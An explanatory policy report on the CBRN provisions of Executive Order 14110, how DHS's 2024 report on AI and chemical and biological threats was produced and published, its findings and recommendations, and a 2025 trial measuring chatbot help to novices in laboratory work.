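# The Executive Order 14110 reports on AI and chemical, biological and nuclear threats

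## What the 2023 order asked for and who was to receive it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. An executive order lets a president instruct federal agencies without a new law, and this one ran to more than forty pages and covered nearly all of them. It called for a report to the President on whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sent Biden that report in April 2024 and published it in June. In May 2024 the Department of Energy (DOE) was preparing a separate classified report on AI and nuclear threats. The law limits classified information to people with a security clearance and a need to know it, and no public version of DOE's report is known.

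CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Chemical weapons poison people, and biological weapons infect them or expose them to toxins from living things. Nuclear weapons cause a nuclear explosion, while radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without one. Sherman (2024) testified in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* that a single incident could kill thousands of people. The testimony was for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

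The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD Office) within DHS wrote the report. Congress established the office in December 2018, combining the department's nuclear detection office with its office of health affairs. Most of its work is practical. Sherman described about 600 air samplers that monitor for biological attacks in more than 30 jurisdictions, along with radiation detectors and training for police, border officers and firefighters. The office had no established programme for testing AI models, though its head, Mary Ellen Callahan, told the same House hearing that it had begun to use AI in cargo screening and disease surveillance.

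The office was also shrinking. In *Securing our Nation from WMDs*, Callahan (2024) reported that the office lost 24 employees, roughly a tenth of its federal staff, between October 2023 and February 2024. She blamed doubts over whether Congress would renew the office, though she was asking Congress for that renewal and had reason to stress the losses. Still, those months cover about two thirds of the time Biden allowed for the CBRN report.

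DOE brought knowledge from its 17 national laboratories and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons and for nonproliferation, the effort to keep such weapons from spreading.

### The report to the President

The order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), deals with CBRN weapons mainly in section 4.4. Subsection (a)(i) gave the Secretary of Homeland Security, then Alejandro Mayorkas, 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN threats. He had to consult the Secretary of Energy and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to consider how AI could help counter the same threats.

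Two further duties followed. Mayorkas was to consult experts from DOE, private AI laboratories, universities and "third-party model evaluators", meaning outside groups that test companies' models. The words "as appropriate" left him the choice of whom to ask, and the clause put no duty on the laboratories to answer. He was then to submit a report to the President describing the progress of this work. It had to assess which types of AI model might present CBRN risks to the United States, and recommend ways of regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication or use of those models, including requirements for safety evaluations and guardrails. ("Publication" here means the release of a model. It has nothing to do with releasing the report.)

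The phrase "types of AI models" made this assignment wider than it may look, because elsewhere the order relies on a narrower term. Section 3(k) defines a "dual-use foundation model" by several tests, all of which a model must meet:

- its developers trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns from the data without human labels;
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
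- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

The first example of such a task is substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against that use. But biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules such as proteins, could easily fall outside the definition because they may be small and trained on narrow data. Section 4.4 has no such limits, so DHS could examine these tools as well as large general-purpose chatbots.

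### Why biology came first

Biden asked for the CBRN work to have "a particular focus on biological weapons". Officials said little in 2023 about why. Vice President Kamala Harris came closest to explaining it in a speech at the US embassy in London two days after the signing, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She described "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions" and AI-enabled cyberattacks as threats to humanity's existence. She did not mention chemical or nuclear weapons. Mayorkas, in a statement that appears in GovCIO Media's *White House Aims to Cut AI Risks to National Security*, spoke only of reducing the risk of AI being used to create weapons of mass destruction, without singling out biological weapons.

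Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thought readers might be surprised to find biosecurity provisions in an order on AI. In *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, CSET took the provisions as a sign that the White House regarded biological risk as a major concern for AI safety.

The order itself offers a more concrete reason. The government thought it could intervene in biology at a commercial step, the sale of synthetic nucleic acids, which are the DNA and RNA that laboratories order by specifying a sequence. Section 4.4(b) assumes that AI could substantially increase the risk of their misuse. It gave the White House science office 180 days to set up a framework encouraging sellers to screen orders and customers. Agencies that fund life-sciences research would then require their grantees to buy from sellers who followed the framework. DHS was to design stress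 tests of the screening and send annual results to White House officials. The Washington Times (2023) described the aim as preventing the use of AI to create dangerous biological materials. The order contains no matching scheme for chemical suppliers or nuclear material.

Callahan gave the fullest account of the mechanism, though only in March 2024, when her office was already working on the report. She told Congress that publicly available models improved researchers' ability to think up novel biological and chemical agents, design experiments and fix procedures that went wrong. As the technology advanced, she said, it would "likely lower the barrier for all actors". She cited no experiment for this forecast in her written testimony. Her account gives a reason to worry about both biological and chemical agents, but because it treats them together, it does not explain well why Biden put one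 of them first.

The study commissioned in section 4.4(a)(ii) also focused on biology, and the clause does not mention chemical or nuclear weapons. Biden gave the Secretary of Defense 120 days to sign a contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on scientific questions. The Academies were to assess how AI could increase biosecurity risks, including through generative models trained on biological data, and how it could reduce them. They were also to consider the security implications of training such models on data that the government held or paid for, especially data on pathogens. The clause set no deadline for completing the study.

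### What companies had to disclose

DHS and the Academies could only ask companies for information, but Section 4.2 made some reporting mandatory under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The section directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing, or intending to develop, potential dual-use foundation models to give the federal government ongoing reports on their training plans, security measures and custody of model weights (the trained parameters, which let anyone who obtains them run the model).

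Under Section 4.2(a)(i)(C), companies were also to report how their models performed in red-teaming, structured testing in which people try to make an AI system produce harmful output or otherwise expose its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Commerce Department, was to write the guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on a short list of dangers. The first was that models could make it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The list also included software vulnerabilities and the possibility of self-replication, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

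A company had to disclose the results of "any" tests it had run on whether its model could help with biological weapons. During the interim period, a company that had run no such tests had nothing to disclose, because the clause did not oblige it to run any. Harris told her London audience that "AI developers" would have to submit safety test results for review, which was broader than the text. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) referred more precisely to large developers.

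Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, each a single arithmetical step. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order also required owners to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in eleven and a half days and the biological one in about seventeen minutes. The lower threshold covered specialised biological models that the "broad data" test might have excluded.

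These disclosures were to go to "the Federal Government" through the Department of Commerce. Neither section 4.2 nor section 4.4 required Commerce to share them with the DHS staff writing the CBRN report.

### The Energy Department's assignment

Section 4.1(b) gave DOE 270 days to develop a plan for building AI evaluation tools and testbeds (facilities for rigorous, repeatable testing), and to carry it out as far as law and funding allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to evaluate whether AI systems could generate outputs representing nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to assess the capabilities that AI systems were projected to have in the near term. DOE was also to develop guardrails against these threats.

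Section 4.1(b) concerns equipment and methods, so DOE could fulfil it completely without giving the President any written assessment of how dangerous existing models were.

No clause in the order required DOE to report on AI and nuclear threats. The only report it assigned to DOE by name, in section 5.2(g)(i), was about how AI could improve the electric grid. On CBRN matters, DOE was otherwise to advise DHS on its evaluation, the White House science office on synthesis screening, and the council of federal data officers on the guidelines it had to write under section 4.7 for reviewing whether government data could help someone build such weapons.

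The White House summary issued on the day of the signing gave a slightly different impression. Industrial Cyber's *President Biden rolls out comprehensive executive order to prioritize AI safety* relayed its statement that DOE and DHS would both address the CBRN risks of AI systems. That is a fair summary of sections 4.1(b) and 4.4 taken together, and a reader could well have inferred two parallel reports from it. Section 4.8 could also have been the source of DOE's nuclear report, since it started work on a national security memorandum that would give agencies further tasks. But this explanation is weak, because the draft memorandum was not due until late July 2024 and DOE already had the report in hand in May. The instruction for the report must therefore have come from outside the order's wording, or from a generous reading of it.

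### The timetable and the recipients

Biden set most deadlines as a number of days from 30 October 2023. Counting forward (2024 was a leap year) gives these dates for the clauses that bear on CBRN threats:

| Section | Who had to act | Task | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2(a) | Commerce | Require company reports | 28 January 2024 | Federal government |
| 4.4(a)(ii) | Defense | Sign contract for the Academies' study | 27 February 2024 | Five officials, for the study |
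| 4.4(a)(i) | DHS | Evaluate CBRN risks and report | 27 April 2024 | The President |
| 4.4(b)(i) | White House science office | Set up synthesis screening framework | 27 April 2024 | None specified |
| 4.1(a)(ii) | Commerce, through NIST | Write red-teaming guidelines | 26 July 2024 | None specified |
| 4.1(b) | DOE | Plan evaluation tools and testbeds | 26 July 2024 | None specified |

Section 4.4(a)(i) explicitly applies its 180-day deadline only to the evaluation and gives no separate date for the report. The natural reading is that the deadline covers both.

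DHS's assessment of which models were dangerous was due 90 days before both DOE's plan for tools to measure the danger and NIST's guidance on how companies should test for it. DHS would therefore have to rely mainly on what experts told it and on any tests others had already run. That may be why the order called for a description of "progress", although its drafters did not explain why they chose that word.

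The White House monitored the order's early deadlines. On 29 January 2024, a day after the deadline for company reporting, Deputy Chief of Staff Bruce Reed was to convene the council of senior officials overseeing the order, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

Every named recipient of the CBRN work was in the executive branch. DHS was to send its report to the President, and the Academies were to send their study to the Secretary of Defense, the national security adviser, the directors of the White House offices for pandemic preparedness and for science, and the chair of the council of federal data officers. The order did not name Congress as a recipient, although Congress would have had to pass any new law that DHS recommended.

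Section 4.4 also does not require the DHS report to be published, though other sections of the order did require publication of reports. Section 4.3(a)(ii) required the Treasury to issue a "public report" on how banks should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks, and DOE's grid report was to be public as well. Section 5.2(h) required the President's council of science advisers to submit to him "and make publicly available" its report on AI in research.

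Section 4.4 does not mention publication, but it does not call for a classified report either. The order also does not mention publishing several reports with no obvious need for secrecy, including one to the President on AI's effects on the labour market, so the omission does not imply secrecy. The decision to publish was left to the administration. Outsiders had little leverage over it, since under section 13(c) the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. DHS went further than the order required when it released a public account at the end of April 2024, which Nextgov's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024) covers.

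## How the DHS report reached the public, April to June 2024

DHS had six months to consult, write and deliver its report. Callahan later gave the fullest account of the consultation in a 1 July 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), a forum for Washington officials and AI experts. Her staff spoke to every major developer of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to international allies, trade associations, think tanks and academics. They then discussed their findings with the other federal agencies "pretty extensively and repeatedly". The Commerce Department's newly created AI Safety Institute took part in the discussions.

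Callahan said the developers were willing to help but had no common method. Some had hired chemists and biologists, some relied on their usual safety and security teams, and some asked whether DHS would look at their work for them. This is only one side's account of the cooperation, and Callahan had an interest in it because she presented the report as proof of her office's value in the same interview. She also said that some of her staff had tried AI tools while working on the report, but that none of the output went into the text.

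The evaluation was due on Saturday 27 April. Press accounts, such as ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats*, report that Biden received it in late April but don't give the day. On Monday 29 April, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) stated that agencies had completed every 180-day action on schedule. If that is right, Biden had the report by the previous weekend.

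### The fact sheet of 29 April

The accounts of the fact sheet and the report here come from journalists and from interviews with Callahan, not from DHS's own copies. The fact sheet may therefore have included points that no journalist mentioned in April.

In its press release of 29 April, DHS (2024) listed the CBRN report among the "new resources" it was unveiling. The release ended with a link to read the report, but the link led to a page headed "FACT SHEET". DHS had sent the report to Biden and published only a short account of it, but a hurried reader could easily have concluded that the report itself had been published.

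Journalists and researchers described the release in different ways. Nextgov wrote that DHS had "released a new report". Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, has the report as issued on 29 April. Barr (2024), in *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors*, came closer for ABC News when he wrote of "selected excerpts", although his opening sentence also had DHS releasing a report that Monday. (He dated Biden's order to three months earlier. It was six.)

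The confusion mattered for anyone checking whether DHS had done what Biden asked. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, ran a public tracker of the order with two other Stanford groups. They marked a task as implemented only if they found enough public evidence apart from the White House's announcement. For the CBRN report they accepted the fact sheet, which they described as "selected findings". That was reasonable, since publication was optional. But the fact sheet could only show them that a report existed, so they could not check whether DHS had properly assessed the types of model that might present CBRN risks, or what rules it had recommended. They last updated the tracker's status entries on 18 June, a few days before the report came out.

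### The weeks in between

In a May interview, published as FedScoop's *DHS official: AI could exacerbate chemical and biological threats*, Callahan described the report as "before the president right now". She said his advisers had recommended making it public, but so far only the fact sheet was available. She did not name the advisers or give their reasons, and the published interview does not indicate whether Biden had agreed. When the report appeared in June, FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* attributed its publication to "apparent suggestions from presidential advisers". The word "apparent" suggests that the reporter was still relying on Callahan's remark and had no separate confirmation. The advice probably led to the release, but neither article explains why the release took until June.

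In the interview, Callahan also disclosed some of the report's contents before its release. She mentioned know-your-customer checks, which establish who a user is and why they want access, for valuable chemical and biological databases that are not openly available online. She compared using the chatbots of the day to having an undergraduate biology student "on your shoulder", with talk of later ones being like a graduate student. The help was then mostly confined to a computer screen. She thought the danger of someone turning it into a physical weapon was three to five years away, and expected that step to remain hard.

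The April coverage included little of this. By May, FedScoop had reported that DHS was worried mainly about the near future, and that Callahan's office had concentrated on chemistry and biology while leaving nuclear questions to DOE. When FedScoop asked Callahan how academic organisations felt about tighter limits on access to specialised databases, she declined to discuss the databases and said only that people broadly supported controls on sensitive data.

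### Friday or Monday

News outlets disagree about which day DHS published the full report. MeriTalk's *DHS Report Weighs Threats AI Poses to Chemical, Nuclear Safety* (2024), published on Tuesday 25 June, says DHS released it the previous Friday, 21 June. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) says DHS released it on Monday 24 June, and adds that Bloomberg Government saw it first.

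Coverage in other outlets does not settle the release date. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), from late June, places the release "last week", which fits the Friday. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) does too, but it is a shorter version of the Nextgov story and adds no independent support. Axios' *DHS: AI holds promises, risks for biosecurity* (2024), published on Wednesday 26 June, places the release of the findings "this week", which fits the Monday. ExecutiveGov cites a DHS statement made on a Monday, but its article is undated and that Monday could be 29 April.

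The simplest explanation is that DHS posted the report on the Friday and publicised it on the Monday, although no outlet describes it that way. The Bloomberg Government story went online at 9:00 UTC, or five in the morning in Washington, so its reporter must have had the text before the working week began, perhaps from an advance copy or the DHS website. MeriTalk's date for the text's first appearance is the better one to use, because it is specific and the reporter gave it after both possible days had passed. The public had only the fact sheet for about eight weeks (53 days by MeriTalk's date and 56 by Bloomberg Government's).

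### What the June coverage added

In April, journalists could report that DHS saw a danger and had recommended steps against it. By late June, they could also describe some of the ways the danger might arise and what DHS wanted done about each. The next table compares the two rounds of coverage.

| Subject | Coverage of 29 April to 1 May | Coverage of late June |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI models | "Distinct types", without names | Biological design tools, and large models built for biology or chemistry |
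| Making a weapon physically | Caution from an outside expert | Laboratory access still a hurdle, but cloud laboratories might offer a way round it |
| Reliability of the models | Nothing | High failure rates, invented answers and doubtful data in some current models |
| Training data | Oversight, in general terms | Keeping sensitive chemical and biological data out of public training material |
| Releasing models | Oversight, in general terms | "Granular release practices" for source code and model weights |

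The most important addition is probably cloud laboratories, which customers can use remotely, because they could help with the main obstacle to producing a weapon, which is making it once it has been designed. Nextgov reported DHS's concern that people could use these laboratories to make weapon components remotely, perhaps anonymously. In April, ABC had reported that AI would probably help more with research and design than with manufacture, but had not mentioned any service that might make manufacture easier.

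Axios reported that some chemical and biological models had high failure rates and confabulated, meaning they produced false output as though it were true. These problems suggested a lower risk. DHS expected further development to make the models more accurate, but Axios added that some AI experts thought certain errors might be much harder to remove, or even central to how the models work. The April stories did not include this information, which was useful for judging the risk in 2024.

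Some of the new details were vague. The coverage does not explain what "granular" release would involve, though it presumably means something between publishing all of a model and none of it. FedScoop also found a proposal for test questions with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses" from language models, but wrote that it was not immediately clear what this would entail.

### Judging the risk from the April coverage

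ABC's headline said that AI technologies "make it easier" for bad actors to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and Barr opened his story with the same claim in the future tense. A reader would reasonably have concluded that DHS was sure AI was raising all four threats. The June text, as quoted by Bloomberg Government, said more cautiously that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks". On 1 July, Callahan told the Washington AI Network that her office had found AI had "not yet" made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat. She wanted safeguards in place before that changed.

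Barr's ABC story also mentioned a "lack of regulations" in chemical and biological security. According to Nextgov, the full report described "known limitations" in existing regulations and their enforcement. Barr's wording might have led readers to think that the country had no rules for dangerous pathogens and chemicals.

Barr did include a useful caution from Javed Ali, a former counterterrorism official at the National Security Council. Ali thought it unclear how far states or groups would use such tools, given the practical hurdles to building a working weapon, and he was especially doubtful that the tools would help anyone make or use nuclear weapons. But this appeared well down the article, as one former official's opinion, and Barr didn't mention that Callahan's office also regarded physical production as a serious obstacle.

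*DHS Flags AI Risks in US Nuclear Security*, a summary that CyberMaterial (2024) published on 1 May, was less accurate. It opened with a "stark warning" about AI-assisted nuclear or chemical attacks and did not mention that DOE was handling the nuclear question separately. Someone who relied on it would have worried most about nuclear threats, on which DHS had the least to offer. On 29 April, the White House had more accurately described the DHS report as dealing with chemical and biological threats.

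The April story in Nextgov was accurate on this point, since it also specified biological or chemical threats. Its headline was about designing weapons of mass destruction, and the story said that DHS had identified risky types of model and ways to oversee them, but it didn't name any. A careful reader would have learned that DHS was concerned but could not have judged how much concern was warranted.

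Alarming coverage continued after the full report came out, although readers could now check headlines against its 24 pages. Bloomberg Government also called the report's message a "stark warning", and Defense One mentioned the stealthy use of cloud laboratories in its subheading. On 1 July, Callahan complained of reports with "fairly breathless language in the headings" and said her own report was meant to be clear-eyed.

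### Whether the published text is complete

DHS could have edited the report during the roughly eight weeks before its release. None of the coverage or interviews cited above mentions removed passages, a redacted version or a classified annex. Callahan did not mention any of these in a later interview either (Nover, *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*). Nor do the published summaries of two podcasts with her (Frazier, Callahan and Patja, *DHS Assistant Secretary Mary Ellen Callahan on AI Threats*, 2024; NatSec Matters, *Keeping AI in Check*, 2024), but these are weak evidence because they are only a few sentences long.

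Some evidence suggests that the report published in June has the same text as the one DHS finished in April. MeriTalk and FedScoop both describe them as the same document. Nextgov called the June publication the "full report", but probably only to distinguish it from the fact sheet. The wording also matches where it can be compared. Barr in April and Nextgov in June quoted the same passage on "intentional and unintentional dangerous research outcomes", word for word, so DHS did not rewrite that passage after April. DHS could still have changed parts of the report that nobody had quoted by then.

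Callahan's own remarks also suggest that the DHS report had only one version. She told FedScoop, the Washington AI Network and Nover that DOE was preparing a classified report, and each time she used it to explain why hers contained little about nuclear weapons. If her own report had a classified part, those were natural moments to mention it, unless she was not free to do so. She told Nover that she did not want to "give away too many secrets" about where the threats lay, so she was holding something back in the interview, but that information may not have been in the report she sent to Biden.

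DHS may have had little to remove. It left the nuclear question to DOE, which kept out much of the material most likely to need classification. FedScoop noted that DHS also recommended in the report that agencies agree on common guidance about what to classify where AI meets CBRN threats, which suggests that they had no settled rule at the time. Without one, and writing for circulation among many agencies, the authors may well have left out sensitive detail from the start. The published text is therefore probably all or nearly all of what Biden received, but only a comparison with his copy could confirm that.

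## What the published DHS report found and recommended

In the published report, DHS argued that AI could enable more people to carry out chemical and biological attacks, and that American rules had not kept up. Callahan told FedScoop that one reason for focusing on these two threats and leaving nuclear weapons to DOE was that much chemical and biological information is on the open internet, where AI models can pick it up, while nuclear research is often on closed or classified networks.

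### From information to a weapon

According to Nextgov, DHS thought publicly available AI tools could make it easier for attackers to learn what a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon should consist of, how to develop it and how to deliver it. Axios reported that public models can also help trained scientists design new molecules and work out how proteins and toxins interact in the body. This help is useful for developing drugs, but a chemist with bad intentions might also use it to develop weapons.

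Callahan also told FedScoop that well-meaning researchers could cause harm by accident, so a system that looked only for criminals would miss some of the danger.

DHS accepted that access to a laboratory was still a hurdle, even for someone with the information needed to make a weapon. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) similarly noted that lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups had tried biological attacks with limited success because the work is so complex. It added that gene editing and DNA synthesis were changing the risks independently of AI. If biological weapons become easier to make, AI may be only part of the reason.

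Cloud laboratories could make the lack of a laboratory or practical skill less of an obstacle, because the company's equipment runs the customer's experiment. But the company receives every order and can refuse it, so the danger depends heavily on whether the company knows who the customer is and understands what the experiment is for. DHS recommended closer oversight of access to cloud laboratories. No journalist reported that DHS had found anyone misusing them.

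Riotta (2024) reported in *US DHS Warns of AI-Fueled Chemical and Biological Threats* that, in DHS's view, existing regulations and export controls did not account for harmful DNA or RNA sequences created with AI. Many controls rely on lists of known pathogens and toxins, and a new sequence may not match anything listed. DHS also saw a risk in AI developers' uneven methods. Some developers had much better access than others to experts on chemical and biological weapons.

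An attacker has to get through every stage, so it matters which stage AI makes easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of attackers can devise a sound plan and that one in 100 of those can carry it out in a laboratory. One in 200 attackers then succeeds. An AI system that gave every attacker a sound plan would double the success rate, to one in 100. A service that let ten in 100 planners do the laboratory work would raise the original rate tenfold, to one in 20. Callahan seems to have reasoned in a similar way. She told Nover that physical production was a "chokepoint" and spoke of "pathway defeat", meaning obstacles at several stages between an attacker's idea and a finished weapon.

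### Chatbots, design tools and synthesis planners

Biden had asked which types of AI model might present these risks. The types DHS discussed differ in what they produce and how much a user must already know.

Chatbots are the kind of model that could most plausibly help someone without scientific training. They answer in ordinary language, so almost anyone can use them, and they can explain a technique to a beginner or suggest why an experiment failed.

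Biological design tools produce sequences or structures. For example, a researcher might specify a target in the body and ask for proteins likely to attach to it. The researcher has to know what to ask for, then make the protein and test it. These tools are more worrying when a trained person uses them to create something new, because the result may not be on any list of controlled agents.

Chemical synthesis planners, or retrosynthesis tools, start with a finished molecule and work backwards to simpler ingredients. They help a chemist who knows which compound to make but lacks a practical way to make it. MeriTalk reported that DHS wanted developers to apply stricter access standards to both biological design tools and synthesis planners.

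These kinds of model can also work together. A chatbot could operate a design tool for a user who doesn't know how to run it, giving that user some of a specialist's capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that both NIST and the British government's technology department recommended investigating such interactions. Journalists covering the DHS report did not mention these interactions.

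The high failure rates and confabulation that DHS acknowledged hinder beginners more than experienced scientists. A design tool may propose a protein that does nothing, and a planning tool may propose a route that fails in the lab. An experienced scientist will catch some of these errors and can test for others, but a beginner often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Unreliable models therefore offer less protection against a small group with real training than against unskilled users.

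### Defensive uses

The order also required DHS to consider how AI could help counter these threats, and the department proposed uses at nearly every stage of an attack. Before an attack, software could look for patterns in data that suggested preparations. During an outbreak, AI could help with disease surveillance and diagnosis. Afterwards, it could help investigators trace a chemical or biological agent to its source. Axios also reported a proposal for tools to monitor countries' compliance with international weapons agreements.

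DHS also wanted agencies and companies to use AI in making protective equipment, vaccines and synthetic antibodies, according to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024). The department recommended including AI in planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear emergencies.

Most of these were proposals, and the coverage contains no figures on how well any of them would work. Callahan told Nover that her office was already using AI to refine its detection algorithms and to search for signs of biological threats. A model that predicts how a toxin acts on the body may also help someone find an antidote, so restrictions that remove that ability would hurt defenders as well as attackers.

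### What DHS based its judgement on

DHS relied mainly on consultation with developers and other experts. No journalist reported a test result from the report, a particular model that DHS had examined, or an estimate of the likelihood of an attack. DHS may have seen companies' test results in private, but there is no public sign that it included any in the report.

DHS had little public research to draw on. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found that published studies with human participants had mostly dealt with planning a protocol or finding information. The examples they cite from 2023 and 2024 could show whether a chatbot helped someone write a better plan, but not whether that person would then succeed at the laboratory work, which DHS considered a main obstacle.

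Other governments had made similar forecasts. A letter from Senator Reed's office (2024) quotes a British government report as saying that advanced AI would "almost certainly continue to lower the barriers to entry" for less sophisticated attackers. DHS used the more cautious "may" in much of its text. The agreement between the two reports is only modest support for the forecast, because officials and researchers in both countries were reading many of the same studies.

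Callahan's statement in July 2024 that AI had "not yet" made these threats easier to create rested on the same kind of evidence. *Counter WMD Official Shares How She Prepares for America's Worst Day*, a Georgia Tech article published after she visited the university that September, reported that AI was not advanced enough to help the average person build such weapons. Both claims were plausible in 2024, but neither came with a published experiment, so they deserve about as much confidence as her warnings.

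### An undergraduate on the shoulder

Callahan prefaced her comparison of ChatGPT to an undergraduate "on your shoulder" with "they say", so she was repeating other people's description and had probably not measured anything herself. She hedged her three-to-five-year estimate for turning such help into a real weapon with "probably". Counted from her May 2024 interview, that range runs from May 2027 to May 2029. In July she spoke of putting safeguards in place now "instead of in five years". She gave no numerical probability for either date.

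Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial so far of whether chatbots help beginners with this kind of laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The chatbots ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

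Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers focused mainly on the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type that gene therapists use. They told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

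Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed the core tasks. With so few successes, a difference of one person is almost no evidence of which group did better.

The chatbots did seem to help with parts of the work. In growing cells, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the chatbot group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, they combined the tasks and estimated that chatbots raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so chatbots could have lowered the chance of success somewhat or more than doubled it.

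Chatbots may still have made some difference to completing the core tasks. The trial gives fairly good evidence against a very large effect but much weaker evidence against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. Because actual rates were so much lower, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

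Callahan's comparison of the models to an undergraduate understated what they knew by 2025 and probably overstated how much practical help they gave. Hong and colleagues cite written benchmarks on which leading models outperformed experts in designing and fixing laboratory protocols. In the laboratory, the chatbots helped people get started but often gave them wrong DNA sequences or the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a flask or what healthy cells look like. A human student working beside the participants could also have shown them these things.

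These errors also support what DHS had acknowledged about confabulation, but later models may not make them. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make significantly fewer errors in analysing sequences, and companies have also released stronger general models since the trial.

The three-to-five-year estimate is harder to check. In October 2026 its earliest date is still seven months away, and the trial took place only about a year after Callahan gave the estimate. The results fit her view that AI then helped mostly with work done on a computer. But the trial did not test weapon-making. Success was easier than in a real attempt because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler. However, the participants were beginners working alone with four hours of chatbot training, and a skilled group might get more out of the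 same models. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their results as a worst-case estimate or applying them to chatbots connected to tools that automate laboratory work. Cloud laboratories are close to that second case, so the trial does little to resolve the main doubt in DHS's argument.

The trial also provides no evidence about biological design tools or synthesis planners used by specialists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the companies whose chatbots were in the trial, helped fund it and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design, and the blinded judging gives some further protection against bias.

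### The recommendations, followed through one tool

To illustrate the main recommendations, suppose a university group is building ProtDraft, a biological design tool that proposes new proteins able to attach to a chosen target in the body. The group wants to help drug researchers, but someone else might use the tool to look for a more harmful toxin. The description below of how the recommendations would apply to ProtDraft is an interpretation, since DHS left many of the details open.

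The group first needs training data. DHS recommended criteria for removing or protecting sensitive chemical and biological data in public databases that AI models could learn from. One example it gave, according to FedScoop, was sequence information linked to toxicity or the ability to cause disease. The people running a protein database might therefore put such entries behind an access check, and ProtDraft would learn less about them. This could make the tool safer, but also worse at recognising a dangerous design or helping with a vaccine. It would not affect copies already in circulation. Callahan accepted that material already on the internet would be very hard to protect, so she put more emphasis on databases that were still closed.

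DHS proposed a standard framework under which third parties would evaluate and red-team AI models before release, and developers of foundation models would report potential hazards afterwards. Outsiders would therefore test ProtDraft before the group released it, and a common method would let the group compare its results with those for other tools. At present each developer can choose its own tests, so a good result may only mean that the tests were easy. The reporting part of the framework might not apply to ProtDraft, because a small specialised tool may not count as a foundation model.

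Callahan told the Washington AI Network that DHS recommended giving developers guidelines and benchmarks for testing their own models. She did not want the government to red-team private models itself. She expected the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department to turn the government's knowledge into unclassified guidance for developers that would not include a list of dangerous recipes.

Some testers would need more information than that guidance could include. If ProtDraft proposes an unfamiliar protein, an ordinary biologist may not know whether it resembles something the government is worried about. DHS suggested training model evaluators and red teams on specific high-risk materials and ways of spreading them, provided that the trainees passed background checks or obtained security clearances. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on AI models whose weights are public, similarly proposes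 that national AI safety institutes work with intelligence and biosecurity bodies and use classified data to shape their evaluations. This could be awkward for a small university group, because the evaluators might be unable to fully explain a problem they found to the people who had to fix it.

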